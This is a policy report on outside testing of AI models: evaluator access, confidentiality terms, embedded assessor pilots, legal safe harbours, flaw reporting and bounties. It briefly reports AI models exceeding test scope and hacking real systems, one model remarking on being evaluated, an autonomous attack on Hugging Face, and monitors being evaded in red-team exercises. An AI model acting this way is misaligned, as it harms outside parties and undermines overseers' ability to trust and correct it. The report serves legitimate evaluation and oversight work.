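A developer that invites outsiders to test a model can show them much more than the public sees. In return, the testers accept its terms on what they may look at, which staff they may talk to and what they may publish. People who test without permission have no such agreement.

Many of these outsiders are not red-teamers, and some only check the developer's own tests. Before launching its open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, OpenAI itself retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside groups have the equipment and skill to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked third-party assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

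### From the public product to internal systems

By default, OpenAI gives its assessors models that are ready for release or meant for the public, and it offers deeper access when a test requires it.

Outside testers' access to an early version can be brief. Apollo Research had a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days. It placed the model in six artificial situations to see whether it would deceive people or commit sabotage. This was red-teaming because Apollo was trying to provoke these failures.

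Assessors who want to know what a model can do need a helpful-only model, or one with some safeguards switched off. Those who tested GPT-5's abilities in hacking and biology used versions with and without safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how such a test went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its hacking safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute was measuring ability, so this was not red-teaming in the narrow sense. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in these tests.

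Reasoning traces are the notes a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers often hide them from customers, but they can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming or plans to deceive someone. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's traces on two of its three days with the model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models, but it wrote more often in its traces that it might be in a test, and in one it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident that the model's behaviour had really improved. Testers who saw only the final answers might have missed this reason for doubt.

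The deepest access is to a developer's staff and internal systems, including its training records, source code and monitoring software. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic red-teaming the software that watches AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

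Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude reached the internet and broke into real systems, and found three. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from the previous January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

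Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for internal access on the grounds that testing a finished model has limits. A model could do damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company monitors every internal use. Apollo gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was already preparing to do this kind of work and stood to gain if developers agreed, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

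### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who assess models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

The agreement defines confidential information broadly, to include what assessors learn about OpenAI's business, technology and research, the work they produce for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement itself. Assessors may use their work for research, teaching or academic publication only if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

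The rule on unreleased models matters most for red-teaming. Anything an assessor creates or discovers by using an unreleased model, or an unreleased version of a model, is confidential. Suppose the company with the health-advice chatbot had used these terms with outside pharmacists. Engineers repaired the version the pharmacists tested before release, so the public never used it. The pharmacists would need written permission to publish that version's failures, even after the repaired chatbot went on sale. A helpful-only model may never be released, so the same restriction could apply to everything they learned from it.

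Another excerpt, which refers to researchers, is less strict. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers do not need OpenAI's approval to publish non-commercial work based on a publicly available version. They may also make disclosures required by law, but must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on the earlier model o1 and the security company Irregular's on GPT-5 all appeared after such a review. These reports show that assessors can get approval, but not how often OpenAI refuses it or asks for changes, since the public would not normally see a rejected report. The excerpts also don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.

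OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result, which removes the most obvious financial pressure.

### The principles of September 2026

OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the document contained four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run.

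One area OpenAI wants assessors to examine is its safety cases. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether OpenAI's teams followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards a model for deception or cheating. This goes well beyond red-teaming, because a red-teamer might discover that a model cheats, but an assessor with training records could look for the reason.

Another area, much closer to red-teaming, is testing the safeguards. Assessors would get "grey box" access, meaning they know something about how the system works but cannot see everything. They would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop people from getting dangerous help with hacking or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how agents behave around access controls and the closed environments meant to contain them.

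The principles give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This delay makes sense for a jailbreak that still works, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a team ignored a condition in its own safety case, because that gives an attacker much less to copy. If the public learned of that finding only after the model's release, the delay could matter as much as a refusal to publish.

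Developers may also request redactions. This restricts assessors less than the written approval required in the 2025 excerpts, if they can refuse the request or at least tell readers that something is missing.

### Outsiders inside the company

Developers had begun to promise much deeper access that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded assessors, who work inside a developer and can see some of its internal systems. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

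Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it.

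Anthropic is also paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed requirements for assessors, including that they hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it may not need Anthropic's money to survive, but a unit set up to do this work could come to rely on it.

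The October announcement also said Anthropic had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let assessors see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

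### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their first assignments concern models during training and internal use, so most don't address whether the public could jailbreak ChatGPT.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Red-teaming and wider assessment |
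| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Wider assessment |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Mostly wider assessment, with some attempts to provoke the behaviour |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Wider assessment |

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training gives models a reason to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke them into trying, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Only the second is a standard red-teaming question. Answering the others depends on the company's records as well as on attacks.

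Apollo plans two public reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms on redaction in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

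Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the system's records showed the gap or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks in informal conversations, but it also makes it hard to report anything that only employees know.

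Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. The right allows Apollo to list the questions it could not assess, which can't replace the missing evidence but means readers need not mistake its absence for a clean result. This right is an improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which made the terms of an agreement confidential.

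Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter arrangement of six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their reasoning traces, and review selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

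Transluce is accepting no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also go to the committee directly.

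OpenAI can have non-public information removed from Transluce's report, though Transluce may say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions. More severely, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The committee will get the complete report. If Transluce found that an internal model regularly deceived its users while the released models did not, the public report could discuss only the released models. Yet Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may arise from internal use.

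METR will choose its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected and the access the two agreed on. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitors again, which METR stress-tested in an earlier exercise. This second assessment would be closer to red-teaming.

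Goodfire's researchers study the internal workings of models. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but it provides less of an outside check than the other three pilots.

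### The promised employee-level access

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilots did not meet this commitment. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported more specific objections from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

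These restrictions would hamper an assessor who doesn't yet know what to look for. A monitoring record shows which alerts a system raised, but an employee could tell an assessor that colleagues routinely ignored those alerts, or that the most worrying project was not on the list. Employees may be less willing to raise such concerns if the assessor has to tell OpenAI about the contact.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

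There is a reasonable case for starting small. Someone with full access to a developer's systems could leak trade secrets or a dangerous model, deliberately or by accident, and neither side has much experience with these arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But OpenAI could have made this case when Altman gave the pledge. In its reply, OpenAI explains why the access is limited but does not show that it is equivalent to an employee's.

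Apollo may already be running into the limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower pilot could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also thought Apollo might not reach a definitive finding. If so, its right to describe its own limits may be the most useful of its publication rights.

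### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in October, about five weeks before it announced the pilots. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

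According to NPR, they also said after their dismissal that they worried OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded assessors. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. When the company announced the pilots, he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access and were not "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

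Both accounts could be true. Employees can break a confidentiality rule while raising a valid concern, and a company can enforce a real rule against people whose criticism it dislikes. To assess the accounts, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers handled, whether they shared it and with whom, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation against employees who raise issues through its channels, and the company has had an anonymous reporting line since 2024. The policy also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, but an embedded assessor is not one, so this right would not by itself protect someone who gave an assessor confidential information. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees may now be more cautious about talking to outsiders, including the assessors who depend on them for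 context.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An assessor can publish criticism even when the developer has the power to block it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic introduced its new access terms, and they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

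This was a review of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and involved no attacks on a model. The report claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind, affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely. It also claims that monitoring and other measures would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

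Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They might therefore not reach the same conclusion about a more capable model.

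Anthropic left some examples out of its public report. These private examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review can learn that the examples exist and count against Anthropic, but cannot check whether METR interpreted them correctly.

METR had much more material for its next review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on the private report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

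For this second review, Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, and it described every redaction important to its conclusions. The embedded team may therefore not be able to publish everything it sees, even though Boero reports that Anthropic has no veto over the team. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence, but they know where they are relying on it.

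### The UK institute's access

Governments can also restrict which outsiders see a model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK's AI Security Institute usually tests such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited Politico reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

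Politico's sources said that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request and that officials wanted to review the models before international partners saw them. A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for confirmation when Kelly's article appeared.

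The reports describe a delay rather than a permanent ban, and the American tests may be thorough. But the institute is one of the few outside bodies with the staff and experience to red-team a frontier model's safeguards, as it showed when it found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. Both companies had released their new models by the time Politico published its report. If the institute had to wait for the American review, any jailbreak it found would be in a product that customers were already using.

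## Testing without an invitation

Once a chatbot is on sale, anyone with an account can try to make it fail. Suppose a pharmacist with no connection to the health-advice company buys a subscription and, after several long conversations, gets the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. She hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement, so she can publish what she found without the company's approval. But the company could close her account or threaten to sue her, and she may struggle to find anyone to report the problem to.

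### Terms of service and account bans

A company's terms of service make its usage policy legally binding. Companies write such rules to stop misuse, but a ban on getting around safeguards applies equally to people who do it to warn the company.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. At least six of the seven prohibited methods used in much published safety research, such as jailbreaks. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

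The researchers knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and had difficulty opening new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The company's terms came to warn users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

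A ban can end more than one project, since researchers often need the same account for their other work. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait for someone else to go first, then do only what that person did without being penalized. Some choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of images, or share their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. They leave out anyone who gave up such research, and they can't show how common the problems were. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcement of usage policies was often lax.

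### Legal exposure

Two American laws worry testers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Both laws were written for conventional computing, and it is unclear how either applies to someone who uses only prompts to get a bad answer from a model.

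Companies and officials had used or threatened to use such laws against security researchers before. Longpre and colleagues give a less direct example from generative AI. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. That dispute was between two large companies, but a researcher without a legal department might still take it as a warning.

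The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing. The department also defined the research as work on security flaws, so the policy may not cover someone testing whether an AI system gives racist answers or bad medical advice.

### The two safe harbours proposed in 2024

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, ban or otherwise penalise people who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. Several of the seven companies already had one, but most covered only conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so testers could not be sure of protection in advance.

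Longpre and colleagues proposed separate legal and technical safe harbours, both covering every kind of output that a usage policy forbids. Under the legal one, a company would waive any terms that prohibited the research, treat it as authorised under the computer fraud act, and promise not to sue under the copyright act. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules allow, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Researchers who broke these rules would lose the protection, but the company would not be the only one to decide whether they had broken them.

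A company that had made this promise could still close the researcher's account, so the technical safe harbour deals with bans. In one version, universities or nonprofit groups vet researchers and give them access. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse that the company traced to it. The University of Michigan played a similar role for outside research on Meta's social media data. In the other, the company handles appeals under published criteria, ideally with independent review, and restores the accounts of researchers it has wrongly suspended.

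Both versions address the same problem, that a company usually can't tell from a conversation whether the user is a researcher or a criminal. Vetting lets the company find out, but it brings back a form of invitation. The paper concedes that a company could accept only a few partner organisations and exclude the more critical ones. Unvetted people, such as the pharmacist, can appeal, but only after a ban that may already have interrupted their research.

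Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had helped write the paper, took the idea to policymakers that June. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

### Where to send a report

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Another 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact, with no formal process.

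Existing channels for reporting AI flaws differ widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of the best known, run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three channels let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel applied to a particular flaw.

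Software companies have long used coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and the company gets time to fix it before the details become public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending this to flaws in AI models, including those that are not security vulnerabilities. The same attack may work on many models, but the researchers who built FLARE-AI found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors, so whoever finds the flaw has to contact each company separately.

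FLARE-AI is an open-source system meant to connect the existing channels, so that people can fill in one form and send the report to several of them. Suppose the health-advice company rents its model from a larger developer, and the pharmacist suspects that the weakness is in the model. Her report would travel as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers determine which further questions appear.
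2. She identifies the product and, if she can, the model and version, and describes what happened. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can fill in up to 30 if she wants to help engineers reproduce the flaw.
3. The system produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and stop there, because by default the system keeps no copy.
4. If she wants to send it, the system suggests recipients based on what she has reported. These could include the health-advice company, the model's developer, an incident database and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws. She chooses among them, and the system delivers the report.
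5. Each recipient checks the report and decides what to do. A coordinator such as CERT can help when several companies have to respond to the same flaw.

This still depends on somebody knowing which products the flaw affects. The pharmacist may not know that a homework app uses the same model. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that companies and agencies subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report tagged "Llama 3.3". The homework company could subscribe to the tag for the model it rents, and would then hear about the flaw without the pharmacist having to find the company.

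The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the system. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports about real flaws they had found. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report to more organisations also creates more chances for it to leak, and the system cannot make a developer reply.

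### What bounties pay for

Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and another 16% had a formal disclosure programme that paid nothing. Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. This table shows how many times those 48 companies' policies accepted or excluded some common types of finding.

| Type of finding | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
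| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The pharmacist's discovery would probably count as a harmful output or a jailbreak, so she might well get nothing for it. To explain such exclusions, Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks might be impossible. Meta said that some problems "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI that some "cannot be fixed directly". These are sensible reasons not to pay thousands of times for one known weakness. Google's point about the user's own session is weaker, because a user who gets hacking instructions can harm people outside the conversation. Piao and colleagues found that most of the 320 public incidents they linked to the companies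 concerned unsafe content, whereas the companies' policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

Some companies keep a separate channel for problems their main bounty excludes, and at least one programme focuses on universal jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues classed nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, as active supporters of AI reports. These companies often accept problems they would otherwise exclude if a tester can demonstrate real harm or reproduce the problem reliably. Of 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

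Some form of safe-harbour clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. That is about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five. The clauses may not cover everything a tester might do. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous.

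In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that it says gives testers clear authorisation and legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the text builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and the company's earlier safe harbour for security research. A standard text saves testers from interpreting a different promise at every company, but it helps them only if the system's owner adopts it.

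### Sexual images of children

No company can protect a tester from criminal law. In some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly get a model to generate certain content, whatever the reason, and sexual images of children are the clearest case. If someone tests whether an image generator will produce them and its safeguards fail, the tester has found a serious flaw but may also have committed a crime. Keeping the image as evidence or sending it to the developer could be another crime.

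For this reason, when someone indicates that a report involves such material, FLARE-AI provides guidance on which authorities to contact and does not process the report further. In the survey of 12 existing channels, only the AI Incident Database got credit for such guidance, although Google also directs people to a separate form for illegal content.

Developers' own staff face the same risk. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, says that they test "with one hand tied behind their backs" while criminals face no such restraint, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument in The New York Times, made after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, that the law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious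 users, which frightens companies away from rigorous testing.

A company may run a legal risk by releasing a model untested, as well as by testing it. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that developers, researchers and company representatives who provide a generative model can face legal risks over what its users create.

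A few lawmakers have responded. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from a law on possessing this material, but stricter federal law still applies there, so testers are only partly protected. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent such abuse, and for clearer rules on when an attempt is a crime. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. According to Newser's summary, she argues that the Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and she fears a similar delay over AI.

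The exemption would have to be narrow, or offenders could claim to be testers. Pfefferkorn's proposal is meant for technology companies that test their own models, so it would not change the legal position of most uninvited testers. It would also permit testing but not require it. Pixel Envy agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, which promotes Grok as "unfiltered", has much interest in making it safer.

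### Security researchers and verified access

In 2026 security researchers complained that closed models had become too restrictive for their work. Most wanted to use the models to find flaws in other software, not to test the models themselves. But the restrictions also affect AI red-teaming, because outsiders increasingly use one model to attack another. A tester whose model refuses to write attacks has to work by hand or switch to a different model.

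Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even in programmes with looser restrictions. According to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026), he said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chris Anley of NCC Group said refusals hinder defence because asking a model to exploit a bug can be an essential step in confirming that the bug is real.

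Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that defenders lose time to refusals and cannot get it back during an attack. Its analysts think this used to be worth accepting for much better models, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes an attack that OpenAI researchers apparently set off by accident while testing one of their systems. Safeguards stopped other closed models from helping the defenders, who eventually got help from an open model.

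These accounts come from a handful of people and companies, and none includes a count of how many researchers have switched. Researchers also have reasons other than refusals to switch. Paolo Stagno of the security company CrowdFense finds the verified-access programmes infantilising, but Begeek reports that he prefers local models for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities anyway, because he does not want an undisclosed flaw to leak through a cloud service or end up in a future model's training data.

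Complaints grew after the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June. The restrictions followed a report that users could get around the models' safeguards, which was at least part of the reason for them, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Fable 5 returned to general access on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Outsiders may now also hesitate to report a jailbreak if they think the government might respond by taking the model away from everyone.

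OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the complaints with verified access, which means they check who users are and relax some safeguards for those they approve. A defender and an attacker may type the same request, so knowing who sent it can help tell them apart. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that advanced abilities should be widely available to defenders, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

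When OpenAI expanded its programme in April 2026, it initially limited the more permissive model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. For GPT-5.5, the company set three levels of access. Everyone could use the standard model for tasks such as reviewing code. Verified defenders could also use it to analyse malware or confirm a vulnerability. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks on systems, and its users faced stronger checks. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red.

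Before granting access to its most permissive model, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large security company can probably show that wider benefit more easily than someone working alone. Neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees access, and the model still refuses some requests from approved users.

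Anthropic has a similar programme, which it expanded in October. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that partners in its Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Vetted users can evidently do a lot of defensive work, but the figure gives little indication of what unapproved researchers could have found with the same access.

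Verified access also does not provide a safe harbour for red-teaming the model itself. OpenAI's rules let approved users test systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and its ordinary usage policies still apply. A researcher could therefore use the model to look for flaws in a client's network, but would need separate permission to attack ChatGPT's safeguards.

### What open weights let anyone test

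People who download a model and run it on their own computers have no account to lose. They can repeat an attack thousands of times, examine the model's inner workings, retrain it, and keep using the same version. Another group can download that version and check their results. The developer of a closed model may change it halfway through a study.

Outsiders have used this freedom to compare models from many developers. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), security researchers at Cisco ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight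 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lack of refusals attracts security researchers to the model but also makes it useful to criminals, and nobody can withdraw the copies that criminals have already downloaded.

Open weights don't remove every legal restriction. Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to use the model if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. Laws against making certain images also apply to people who generate them at home.

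Cisco's test included gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which runs on different models behind OpenAI's filters, monitoring and account controls. An attack that works on an open model may also work on a closed one, but testers can only find out by trying it on the closed model.

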